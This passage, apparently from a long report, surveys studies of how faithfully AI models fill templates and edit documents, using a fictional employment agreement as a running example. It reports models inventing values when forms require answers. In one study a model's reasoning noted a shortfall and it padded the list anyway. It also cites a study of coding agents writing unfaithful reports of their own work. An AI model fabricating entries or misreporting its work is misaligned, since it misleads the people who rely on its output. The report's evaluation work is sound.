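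A word-by-word comparison also can't measure differences in meaning. Changing "thirty days" to "30 days" counts as much as changing it to "sixty days". This strictness is useful for locked text, because the user asked for no changes and a person can quickly approve a harmless one.

### Checking prose claim by claim

Newly written text has no gold answer to compare with. A cover letter explaining Duarte's agreement could be accurate in countless different wordings. The usual method is to split the text into small claims and test whether the source supports, or entails, each one. With R ⊨ c again meaning that source R supports claim c, the support score is:

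> **support = (number of claims c in the output for which R ⊨ c) ÷ (total number of claims in the output)**

Suppose the letter says, "Calder Printing is hiring you as a full-time press operator from 1 March 2027." This makes four claims: Calder Printing is hiring Duarte, the job is full-time, the job is press operator, and it starts on 1 March 2027. The note names the employer and the job, and the template says "full-time", but neither gives a start date, so the score is 75%. A checker that treated everything before the date as one claim would give the same sentence 50%. Scores from two systems are comparable only if both split text the same way.

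The method grew out of work on attribution. In 2023, Hannah Rashkin and colleagues set out a standard called "attributable to identified sources", under which a statement passes if a reader could fairly put "according to this source" before it. FActScore, published the same year, broke long answers into "atomic facts" and checked each against a reference. ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies, according to *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026).

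ChatGPT wrote those biographies from memory, so FActScore mainly tested factuality. The same calculation tests faithfulness when the reference is the material given to the model, and template filling always has such a reference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that these checks work only where a suitable reference exists, which rules out much open-ended advice.

A contract term such as a non-compete clause can't be checked against an existing fact, so the checker should determine whether the template or the instructions provide for it.

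Small models trained for the purpose can make the entailment judgment, as can general chatbots prompted to judge whether the document supports the claim. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) ranks two of the small models, AlignScore and MiniCheck, among the most accurate options. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* compares both kinds on 11 collections of documents and claims, with each claim labeled supported or unsupported.

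Some cheaper methods are less suitable for contracts. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) warns that lightweight checkers can miss invented content that stays on the source's topic. Invented contract terms usually do, such as a non-compete clause added to an employment agreement. SelfCheckGPT generates several answers to the same request and treats disagreement among them as a warning sign, without checking the source. It therefore misses a non-compete clause that the model adds every time.

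A support score can also reward saying very little. Under the checking prompt in *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), one invented detail fails a response, but leaving information out does not. A contract with every slot empty would pass. FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark that asks models to answer only from a supplied document, guards against this by also checking whether the response answers the question. In an example from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a model was asked why a company's revenue fell and replied that the company "faced challenges". The document supports that reply, but it fails because it doesn't explain the fall in revenue.

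### One bad clause among fifty

A contract can have a high average score even when its most important claim is invented. If 49 of its 50 claims come from the source and the other is the invented ban on working for competitors, its support score is 98%. Adding 50 harmless, supported claims would raise the score to 99%, but Duarte would be no better off.

One response is to fail the whole document for a single unsupported claim, as FACTS Grounding does. This is suitably strict about the non-compete clause, but equally strict about a superfluous expression of goodwill such as "Sincerely yours". Longer documents are also more likely to fail. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a document with 50 claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim and therefore failing.

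Severity weighting is a compromise. Each claim gets a weight w according to how much harm it would do if it were invented:

> **weighted support = (sum of w over the supported claims) ÷ (sum of w over all claims)**

If the non-compete clause has a weight of 50 and the other 49 claims each have a weight of 1, the score falls from 98% to 49 ÷ 99, or about 49%, which better reflects how bad the contract is.

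Choosing the weights is difficult. A lawyer for Calder Printing and a lawyer for Duarte might rank the same terms differently, and a small change to a deadline can matter more than an added paragraph. FActScore and FACTS Grounding avoid this problem by weighting all claims equally. Even a weighted average can hide a serious fabrication if the document is long enough. For contracts, it seems safer to list every unsupported payment, deadline, duty or waiver separately and require a person to approve each one, whatever the overall score.

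### How legal research tools scored

In the best-known measurement in law, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), human graders assessed how research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters answered 202 questions. These tools search a legal database before answering. The team published its questions in advance, so it couldn't later pick the ones that made the tools look bad.

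The graders judged whether each answer was correct and, if so, whether it was grounded. An answer was correct if it was factually accurate and relevant, and a single false statement made it incorrect. A correct answer was grounded if its key statements cited legal documents that supported them. If the cited document didn't support the statement, the answer was "misgrounded", and if the key statements had no citation, it was "ungrounded".

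Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. By that definition, the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, had the highest rate. In one answer, it credited the Supreme Court with a rule about loan collateral that was the opposite of what the court had decided.

The tests took place between March and May 2024, so the figures describe early products, not the ones lawyers can buy now. The definitions are still more useful than the figures. The researchers quote a LexisNexis claim of "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in that the links led to real documents. A tool could meet that standard by citing the same famous case in every answer, even when it was irrelevant.

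Other results show why a hallucination rate is not enough on its own. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on a little over one question in six. But Lexis+ AI gave accurate, grounded answers 65% of the time, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers 62% of the time, often because its document library was smaller. Westlaw's answers also had more opportunities to contain a false statement because they were longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

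These rates reflect the quality of a tool's search as well as its faithfulness to the source. If the search found a case from the wrong state and the model described it perfectly, the graders would still call the answer misgrounded. That is sensible for judging whether a lawyer can rely on the product. For template filling, where the user supplies the source, this would count as a search error rather than a writing error.

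### How far to trust an automatic checker

Magesh and colleagues graded answers by hand because they didn't think AI tools could be trusted to check themselves on legal questions. Hand grading is slow, and graders can disagree even with a written rulebook. When a fourth grader rescored 48 of the answers, the new labels matched the original ones 85.4% of the time.

Automatic judges do worse on the evidence from FACTS Grounding. Its current version uses two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* compares them with human ratings of 320 responses. Each had a macro-F1 of about 65%, which is the average of its F1 scores on supported and unsupported responses. Working back from the published precision and recall gives the actual counts:

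| Judge | Unsupported responses caught (of 68) | Supported responses wrongly failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more than half of the responses that human raters considered unsupported. GPT-5 caught two-thirds of them, but it also rejected more than a quarter of the responses that the raters considered supported. A judge that approved everything would have agreed with the raters on 79% of responses, more often than either model did.

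Such errors may largely cancel out in a ranking of models over the 1,719 examples that Google DeepMind (2024) released, but they matter much more for a single contract. If 10 contracts in 100 had an invented term and GPT-5 made errors at these rates, it would flag about 32 of the 100. Only 7 of those 32 would have an invented term, and it would miss the other 3 contracts with invented terms.

AI judges can also favour their own outputs. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) found that, in the first version of the benchmark, models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. This doesn't always happen. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked a rival narrowly ahead of itself for faithfulness, although two other judges ranked it first. Using several judges usually helps, but the same paper found that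 the best single judge sometimes beat a majority vote.

Published error rates are hard to compare because they come from different checkers. Vectara, a software company, runs a leaderboard on which models summarise articles. Its own checker scores each summary from 0 to 1 and counts scores below 0.5 as hallucinations. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), which copies the leaderboard's May 2026 results, lists rates of 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B on a different leaderboard, which gives its judge human-annotated examples.

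The test material and the checkers differed between the 2025 and 2026 figures, so the apparent drop in the faithfulness of Google's models isn't evidence that they got worse. Neither leaderboard tests contracts or forms, where a model has less freedom than in a summary but a single invented detail can do more harm.

Checkers built for a particular kind of document can do much better. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) tests a specialised checker on the reports that AI coding agents write about their own work. The checker had an F1 of 88.91% at finding unfaithful claims, against 67.92% for a baseline method. In one case it flagged a claim that a web page loaded more results on scrolling, when the user actually had to press a button. A checker designed for contracts might improve by a similar amount, but the result for code doesn't establish that.

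Even a perfect checker of this kind would measure faithfulness, not factuality. For this reason, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that a high score from its own method could create a false sense of security.

Checks on template filling can avoid much of this uncertainty by using a model as the judge only where simpler methods don't work. In Duarte's agreement, a program can compare the locked words with the template and the five slot values with the note. Any words left over are additions nobody asked for. A cover letter or a long description of duties would still need claim-by-claim checking, preferably by a person for any claim that would make someone lose money or a right.

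## Do models leave a field blank when the source has no answer?

Some do, but a model that reports that an answer is missing in one format may invent one in another. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models questions whose answers weren't in the source and varied only the format of the reply. GPT-5.5 made something up in 2% of trials when it could answer in prose, and in 100% when it had to complete a form with required fields.

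### Questions with no answer in the source

Usman, an independent researcher, generated 40 social media posts from templates. Each post had engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people had reacted. Since the input contained no reactions, any definite answer was invented, and a program could score the completed forms without a judge. A second set of 20 customer-support tickets gave details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but replaced the customer's words with a note about an untranscribed call. To catch models that abstain from everything, Usman also ran versions that included the replies or the transcript.

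There were four formats:

- prose, in two to four sentences;
- a schema with escape values, which are permitted entries such as "insufficient_evidence" or null that let a model abstain inside the schema;
- a schema with required fields and no escape values, which for the posts meant a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction;
- a schema under constrained decoding, with and without escape values (five models only).

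Two rates summarise the results:

> **coerced fabrication rate = (outputs with an invented value) ÷ (all outputs), under required fields**
>
> **escape utilisation rate = 1 − (share of outputs with an invented value), under escape values**

Both rates count a form as containing an invention if at least one entry is invented, and count a refusal as not inventing. The table gives the share of answers about the posts that contained an invention. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except for Opus 4.8 in the two schema formats, which had 53.

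| Model | Prose | Escape values | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Six other open-weight models | 92–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

All nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reached 100% under required fields. With GPT-5.5, that makes ten of the 13.

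Of the three Claude models, Haiku refused the required schema every time and explained in prose why it couldn't fill the fields honestly. Sonnet invented content in 90% of trials, whether or not it had escape values. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials and invented content in 7. Usman concludes that resistance depends on training rather than size, which is plausible, since the smallest and largest models both mostly refused. But Haiku made up reactions in 55% of its prose answers, so it wasn't simply more honest than Sonnet.

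Adding escape values worked for GPT-5.5 and mostly for Opus, but the open-weight models rarely used them, apart from Gemma 4 26B, which avoided inventing in 40% of trials. Usman then tested five open-weight models under constrained decoding, which prevented them from refusing in prose but still let them choose escape values. All five invented something in every trial. They never chose an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction, but they chose one 12 times for a fourth field, on how controversial the post was.

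Usman infers that the models use an escape value only when they don't have to give up an answer to do so. There is too little data to support this. One model accounts for nine of the 12 uses and another for the remaining three, so the other three models never used an escape value. A habit of filling in every field would explain their behaviour just as well.

### Closed lists and quotations

On the support tickets, GPT-5.5 again invented nothing when it wrote prose or had escape values, but it invented something in all 20 trials with required fields. In those trials, it always picked a customer sentiment from the closed list, which had no escape value. For example, it chose "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. It also made up complaints in 3 of the 20 trials. It never made up the quotation, because that text field let it write "no quote available" instead, although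 the abstract of Usman's paper says that the model "quotes customers it never heard".

No Claude model invented customer details in any format. When the fields were required, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, while Opus returned structured data in its own layout, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. When given the transcript, all four models filled every field correctly, so they weren't just avoiding support tickets.

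Sonnet invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials, so a rate measured on one kind of form may not apply to another. Usman suggests that safety training may treat inventing a person's words as worse than summing up a crowd's mood, or that a request for a verbatim quotation may make the invention more obvious.

### Why would a model fill the field?

Usman's explanation is that developers train models to treat following a format as a hard rule and admitting ignorance as only a preference, so when the two conflict, models follow the format unless their training has covered that conflict. A further experiment supports this. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment had cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. When the fields were required, the same instruction made no difference to four of six models, with ten trials each. It did work on one open-weight model, Phi-4,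 whose rate of invention fell from 100% to 0% because it entered null everywhere.

The explanation fits GPT-5.5 well, because the model's prose answers identified the data as missing. It doesn't explain why some models left escape values such as "insufficient_evidence" unused. Entering one obeys the schema, so the hard rule doesn't conflict with reporting that the data is missing. These models either tend to give a definite answer in any format or fail to detect that they have no basis for one.

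Usman didn't examine these models' training. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with rewards of different sizes for valid format, and to give some copies examples where the honest response is to break the format. If Usman is right, the coerced fabrication rate should rise with the reward and fall with the examples, even if the copies are equally honest in prose.

There is some evidence that a model can detect a gap and still fill it. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked models to list items in a document, such as the requests in an email, under a schema that set a minimum number of items. Some documents contained fewer items than the minimum. When one model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote out its reasoning first, it often padded the list anyway. A phrase search found that the reasoning mentioned the shortfall in 88% to 89% of those padded answers. That model, at least, seems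 to have prioritized the required format over its own finding that the document had too few items.

### The cost of an honest refusal

Haiku's refusals were honest, but software that expects structured data treats a prose explanation as an error. Usman calls this the "refusal tax". If an employer generates hundreds of agreements overnight, each refusal stops a document until someone looks at it, and the employer may be tempted to switch to a model that never refuses. On the posts, only GPT-5.5 with escape values made no inventions and no format errors. Opus's structured refusal is a partial remedy, because a program can read the reason and pass it on.

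Automatic retries can turn an honest answer into a false one. Many software libraries respond to invalid output by sending it back to the model with the error message. Barali and Paudel did this with lists that were shorter than the schema's minimum. After the retry, 69.0% of these lists from Qwen3.5-9B had more entries than the document supported, up from 10.0% before it. Kimi K3's share was 78.3%, up from 14.0%. An error message about a missing start date would similarly push the model to add content, although this test used short lists rather than refusals.

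### How well do the conclusions hold up?

Format clearly affects fewer models than the figure of ten out of 13 suggests. Eight of the nine open-weight models already made up reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers, so their rates had little room to rise when fields were required. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 e4B had rates more than 20 percentage points higher with required fields than in prose. Haiku stopped making up reactions altogether when fields were required. The prose figures are also less certain than the others because a language model judged the answers.

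The samples are small, but this matters little for the largest effect. Invented answers in all 40 trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 91%, which is still far from 2%. A bigger problem is that a single author generated all the material from templates, in English and on only two subjects. Usman also reached the closed models through coding tools that may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that such instructions could only have reduced the effect, but an instruction to get on with the task could have increased it.

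Sentiment is also easier to guess than most contract terms. A post's 12,400 likes suggest that some people responded well to it, and "mixed", which GPT-5.5 chose in one example, may be the closest option to "don't know" on a closed list. Ines Duarte's note gives no hint of her start date, so models might be more careful about filling it in.

Models sometimes make up precise values they can't calculate. *PEN-STACK* (2026), which presents software for planning changes to genomes, includes a test of how models respond to requests for six values that only specialised tools could calculate, such as a predicted number of off-target sites. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had refused all of Usman's required forms, made up 98.8% of the values. With a second, "coached" prompt, it made up none, and even a very small open model's rate fell from 97.1% to 2.1%. Instructions can therefore work much better than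 they did in Usman's test.

Barali and Paudel's study is the closest thing to a replication. They registered their plan in advance and tested eight open-weight models on 558 real documents. For the 105 documents that contained nothing of the kind requested, these are the shares of answers that listed something anyway:

| Condition | Answers with at least one entry |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.9% |
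| Minimum of one, shown in the schema | 42.3% |
| Minimum of one, enforced by the decoder | 82.4% |
| Minimum of one, enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 30.0% |

The results confirm that models make false entries when a form gives them no way to mark an answer as missing, but they contradict the idea that open-weight models ignore options such as "N/A". One reason may be that the prompt also told the models to use "N/A" when the information wasn't available. The option worked less well when a list required at least three or five items and the document contained fewer. In those cases, it cut the share of padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. The two smallest models barely used the option.

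Most of the padding was copied from the document. When asked for at least three requests from an email that contained one, Qwen3.5-9B gave the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan", as the third. A check that each entry appears in the source would miss this kind of error. Barali and Paudel tested no closed models, so their study can't confirm the GPT-5.5 result.

Models do better on real forms where they may leave blanks. Pather, Fouché and colleagues (2026), in *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, had nine models transcribe 49 handwritten South African maternity records. The models filled in between 6% (GPT-5.4) and 23% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of the empty fields. The rate was far higher for some fields, such as the patient's HIV status at her first visit, which seven of the models filled in 96% of the time on average when it was blank.

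That field and the others with the worst rates all had closed lists, but the lists may not be the whole cause. For several of those fields, the prompt included an instruction to write "0" for an empty box. Removing the lists of permitted values from the template changed the overall rate by two points or less for eight of the nine models.

Leaving a field blank when the source has the answer can be a more common error than inventing an entry. In *CRAFT*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 systems on filling in spreadsheets, using a small Gemini model. About 96% of the fields filled by the seven most accurate systems needed an entry, but these systems left 29% to 48% of the answerable fields blank. The 96% doesn't give an invention rate, because it also depends on how many fields should have stayed empty. The omissions suggest that a form that allows blanks also needs a check for missing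 answers.

### A benchmark that requires false entries

Evaluations can also reward a model for filling the gap. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, tests how well models turn images into structured data. Its prompt includes rules for required fields whose values aren't in the image. The model should use the schema's default value if there is one. Otherwise, for a closed list, it should enter the first value on the list. For other fields, it should usually enter "#" for text, 0 for a number, false for a yes-or-no question and 1 January 1970 for a date. It may enter null only where the schema allows it.

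The team applied the same rules when it created the correct answers, so a model matches the answer key if it enters the first value on the list, but not if it indicates that the source has no answer. The rules keep the output valid and make scoring predictable. Nobody is likely to mistake "#" for a name, but 0, false and the first value on a list look like real data, even though the same prompt tells models never to hallucinate values.

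In Duarte's agreement, these rules would give a start date of 1 January 1970, which someone would probably notice. If the note hadn't mentioned training days, the rules would give "false" and the program would leave out clause 5. She could then lose five days a year, and nothing on the page would show that "false" was a guess.

Feng and colleagues also used their process to produce 114,000 training examples for one of Apple's own models. Usman's explanation depends on this kind of training, but Apple's use of it doesn't show how OpenAI trained GPT-5.5.

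### Making room for a missing start date

The start date in Duarte's agreement needs a permitted entry that means "the note doesn't give one". In a schema, the field could look like this:

```json
"start_date": {
  "type": ["string", "null"],
  "format": "date",
  "description": "The date the job starts. Enter null if the note does not give one."
}
```

The field should still be required, so that the model has to enter null rather than skip it. The description specifies when the model should abstain, as Barali and Paudel's prompt did. A free-text field would also allow "not stated", but it would allow added terms just as easily.

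Fields with a fixed list of answers also need a clearly defined option for when the source has no answer. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) had two models mark facts in hospital discharge summaries as "yes", "no" or "not documented", using three differently worded prompts. Most of the disagreement between prompts disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented". For training days, "no" should mean that Calder Printing has decided against them, and "not stated" should mean that someone needs to ask. If the form also has a list of special terms, it shouldn't require a minimum number of them.

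An escape value is less useful if the model misjudges the evidence. In *EviBench*, Shan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer questions about products in online sales broadcasts and to classify the evidence as complete, partly missing but sufficient, insufficient or conflicting. The model with the most correct answers (86.83%) classified the evidence correctly in only 38.50% of cases. The second figure somewhat exaggerates the danger, because confusing "complete" with "partly missing but sufficient" also counted as an error.

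When the software receives null, it should print a visible gap or ask the user, as an agent in *Fara-1.5* (2026) did when a required answer was missing. It shouldn't send the form back to the model with only an error message. An agent also shouldn't search for the date without permission. *GapLeak* (2026) warns that an agent can often get a missing value from more sensitive sources it can access. A date from a manager's private email might be correct, but the user never agreed to that search.

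Models differ so much in their use of escape values that Calder Printing should test its own system before relying on it. It could take 50 old notes that include a start date, delete the date from each and count how many of the completed forms have null in the start date field. It should also run the original notes to check whether the model leaves out dates it was given.

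## Do models keep wording they were told not to change?

Even a model that fills every slot correctly can damage a template, because it also has to reproduce the text around the slots. Models can do this reliably when the protected passage is short and clearly marked. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, had Gemma 4 31B reword 80 short passages while copying one sentence in each exactly. It copied the sentence correctly all 80 times. The instructions also told it to keep every fact and qualification in the rest of the passage, but a review of 24 of the rewrites found a possible change of meaning in 20.

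A contract has far more locked text than one sentence, and the instructions often don't say exactly where that text begins and ends.

### An employment template in five versions

Lauritsen and Westermann tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o on a tenant's letter to a landlord, a sale contract and an employment agreement. The letter and the sale contract came with a list of requirements, and the employment agreement came as a template with five slots. The researchers wrote five flawed drafts of each document, most of them missing some information. The model listed questions for the user, the researchers answered them, and the model wrote a corrected document.

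| Document | Questions covered everything missing | Corrected text followed the instructions | No made-up facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord letter | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sale contract | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Employment template | 100% | 20% | 100% |

Only one of the five employment agreements followed the template, though none contained a made-up fact. The prompt told the model to ask only about the template's variables, but it sometimes also asked about details the template had already fixed, such as the number of seminar days. When the researchers answered, the model often changed the locked text to match. These changes didn't count as made-up facts, because the researchers counted only facts that appeared in neither the draft nor the answers. In one case the model also got the conditional section wrong.

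The same thing could happen to clause 5 of Ines Duarte's agreement, which gives her five training days a year. If the model asks how many days she gets and the user types "ten", the model may write "ten", which contradicts the template. Calder Printing may give all its employees five days, and the user may have no authority to change that, though the model could reasonably assume that the newer answer replaces the template's number. A check for invented facts would miss the problem because the user supplied the number, but a word-by-word comparison with the template would catch it.

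This result comes from an old model and very few documents. One success in five is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 72%. The prompt for the final document also asked only for text that "directly corresponds to the instructions", and didn't tell the model to keep the wording between the slots. The experiment is therefore better evidence that GPT-4o failed to identify the locked text than that it ignored an instruction to preserve it.

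### Twenty edits in a row

A contract usually goes through several versions, so a model may have to preserve the same wording many times. In April 2026, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville published DELEGATE-52, a test of this kind of repeated editing, in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They paired each edit with its inverse. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers didn't need to write a correct answer for each edit.

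They chained ten of these round trips, making 20 edits, and measured how much of the original survived. If s is the original document and ŝₖ is the version after k edits, the reconstruction score is:

> **RS@k = sim(s, ŝₖ)**

Here sim is a similarity score from 0 to 1, usually given as a percentage. The team wrote a separate program to calculate it for each of 52 domains, which include recipes, music notation and crystallography. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't.

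All 19 models damaged the documents. After 20 edits, the best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. Python code was the exception, with 17 models keeping at least 98% of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. A separate analysis found that GPT 5.2 did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose, which suggests that contracts may be damaged more.

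Four OpenAI models lost another 6 percentage points on average when they were given tools to read and write files and run Python. Laban and colleagues didn't include a search-and-replace tool. A model could overwrite a whole file or write a program to change it. GPT 5.4 did each about half the time, while the older GPT 4.1 mostly overwrote files. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tools that change one passage and leave the rest of the file untouched.

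### How small errors add up

If every round trip preserves a share p of the content, pⁿ is left after n round trips, so small losses add up. A model that loses 1% of the remaining text at each edit will have 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, left after 20 edits.

The table applies this formula to the three best models, using the share each one kept after its first round trip.

| Model | Kept after 1 round trip | Predicted after 10 | Measured after 10 |
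|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 55.6% | 71.5% |

The real decline was slower than the formula predicts. One reason is that most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so later round trips repeated earlier ones, and repeated edits do less new damage. When the team used a single pair of edits for all ten round trips, GPT 5.4 kept 87.1% of the content, compared with 66.9% when it cycled through different pairs. Another likely reason is that the averages combine documents that lose much of their content early with others that lose little at any stage. The losses still continued, and GPT 5.4 was down to 58.7% after 100 edits.

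Most of the damage also comes from large, sudden losses, which the smooth averages don't show. For every model, at least 80% of the total loss came from round trips in which a document lost 10 points or more. GPT 5.4 had such a failure in 13.9% of runs on the first round trip and in 55.2% of runs by the tenth. The other runs, almost half, had no such failure. A contract that has come through three revisions intact could still lose an important clause in the fourth, so checking only the early versions isn't enough.

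### Deleted, altered or invented?

A low reconstruction score can mean that the model deleted, changed or made up content, so the 25% loss doesn't measure how often models make things up. The score also doesn't show which of the two edits in a round trip caused the damage.

Laban and colleagues identified deletions by counting items, such as the ingredients in a recipe, before and after. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for two of the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. They called the rest "corruption", which includes altered values, invented content, duplicates and items in the wrong order.

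Counting items can also miss a deletion. If a model dropped Duarte's training-days clause and added a ban on working for competitors, the agreement would still have five clauses, so the method would record no deletion even though she had lost a benefit and gained a restriction.

### How similar is this to revising a contract?

The test is realistic in some ways. Each edit took place in a new session with no memory of the earlier ones, much as different people might return to a contract over several weeks. The model also had to ignore related files it didn't need.

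But most of the edits were more drastic than a typical contract revision. Changing a notice period is a local edit, and the team found that local edits did less damage than splitting and merging documents. They also chose domains with specialised file formats rather than generic office documents. Nobody checked the text between edits, whereas lawyers negotiating a contract normally compare each new version with the last and can restore a missing clause.

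Longer documents, however, lose more. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of documents with about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9% of those with about 10,000, and many commercial contracts are longer still. The 25% figure therefore can't be applied to contracts, though a few small, reviewed changes should cause much less loss.

After the paper attracted attention, the team made a similar point in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The post describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and its tools as simpler than those in commercial products, which can add checks and human review. That is a fair limit on the result, but the post gives no measurements of how well those products preserve documents.

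### How newer systems do

Later tests of such products had mixed results. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents on 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word, checking both that the requested change was made and that relevant surrounding content was preserved. Claude Code, running Opus 5, passed 87.5% of the tasks with one edit and 84.4% of those with several. Three human participants averaged 85.2% and 69.4%, respectively. The other agents scored much lower, with the weakest passing 47.3% and 29.2%.

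An agent can fail this test without changing the wording, for example by typing bullet characters instead of creating a real Word list. The scores probably understate how often agents keep the text, but they suggest that the best current agent can make small edits about as carefully as a person.

Preserving everything else in a file is harder. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, tested three products on 170 edits to existing office files. On the 50 easiest tasks, OpenAI's Codex, labelled as running GPT-6 Sol, made every requested change, but a hidden sheet became visible in eight spreadsheets. No product passed any of the 50 hardest tasks, each involving a linked spreadsheet, presentation and document. In all 49 sets of files Codex delivered for these tasks, the checker found differences in document text that should have stayed the same.

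The products may have done better than those zeros suggest. Wu and Wu warn that their exact checks can reject acceptable alternatives, and no independent reviewers graded the files. But some failures were clearly serious. In one task, another product, WorkBuddy, changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as requested, but also dropped the condition that the invoice had to be compliant. In a real contract, that could oblige a customer to pay a defective invoice.

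### Rewriting the document or changing one passage

A model that returns a complete new version of a document has to generate every word again, including the ones nobody wanted to change. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) estimates that a program could instead produce 74% to 98% of an edited text by copying whole lines from the original. In a targeted edit, the model specifies only the passage to replace and the new wording, and software leaves the rest unchanged.

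To change Duarte's salary, the model would return something like "in clause 2, replace 4,200 with 4,500". A reviewer then has one change to approve, and the model cannot alter the notice period while making it.

Editing only selected lines works only if the tool allows the kinds of edit people need. In *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026), a model tried to fix 192 planted defects in short scientific articles by replacing a few numbered lines. The software accepted 75% of its edits. The other 48 failed because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format didn't allow. A more explicit instruction raised acceptance to 100%. In Yang's product, a failed edit triggers a rewrite of the whole section, which brings back the risk of changing wording that should stay the same. Deleting a clause is routine in contract work, so a contract tool would need a proper way to do it.

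A targeted edit can also be wrong, so it still needs checking. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RevGuard*, compared several ways of editing scientific and technical documents when something goes wrong between the edit and the final save. They planted the faults themselves, such as the removal of a protected passage, so their results show which faults get through and not how often models cause them. Each method had about 180 attempts:

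| Method | Tasks completed | Planted faults that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Replace an exact passage, no further check | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Replace a passage, then check it against a list of permissions | 161 of 180 | 0 |

The permissions specified which files the model could change, how many lines it could alter and which passages it had to keep. The software showed the result before saving it and saved only that exact version. The models were fairly small and the tasks were all short edits, but the difference between the last two rows is large. Much of the value of a targeted edit seems to come from the check it makes possible.

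Even with those permissions, a model can edit the wrong text. In a follow-up experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model tried to change a heading but changed the same words in a hidden comment. The software accepted the edit because it broke no rule. In a contract, "thirty days" might appear in both the notice and payment clauses, so a reviewer should see the surrounding sentence as well as the changed words.

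Rewriting also makes an error harder for an automatic reviewer to catch. Kaliutau changed one expression in each of the 80 passages, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent", and asked four models whether the meaning was the same. Kaliutau showed them each altered sentence twice, once with the surrounding text unchanged and once with it reworded. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when the surrounding text was unchanged and 60 of 77 when it was reworded. One of its explanations described the change from "often" to "always" as minor.

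All four models' error rates rose by 23 to 60 percentage points when the surrounding text was different. The rewrites often also contained other possible changes of meaning, which should have given the models more reason to reject them. A short checklist covering points such as certainty, frequency and scope cut DeepSeek's wrong approvals to 1 of 78, but Gemma still wrongly approved 19 of 80. The test used models as reviewers, so it doesn't show how much rewriting would mislead a lawyer.

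The main drawback of targeted edits is that they can change too little. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether models that change a fact in a scientific paper also update the statements that depend on it. On the hard cases, where the connection was only implied, even the best system missed about 30% of the necessary updates. Suppose Duarte's agreement comes with a cover letter that gives her annual salary as $50,400. A targeted edit could correctly raise her monthly pay to $4,500 in clause 2, but unless someone also changes the letter to $54,000, she will receive two documents with inconsistent pay figures.

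## When may a model supply a term that the parties left out?

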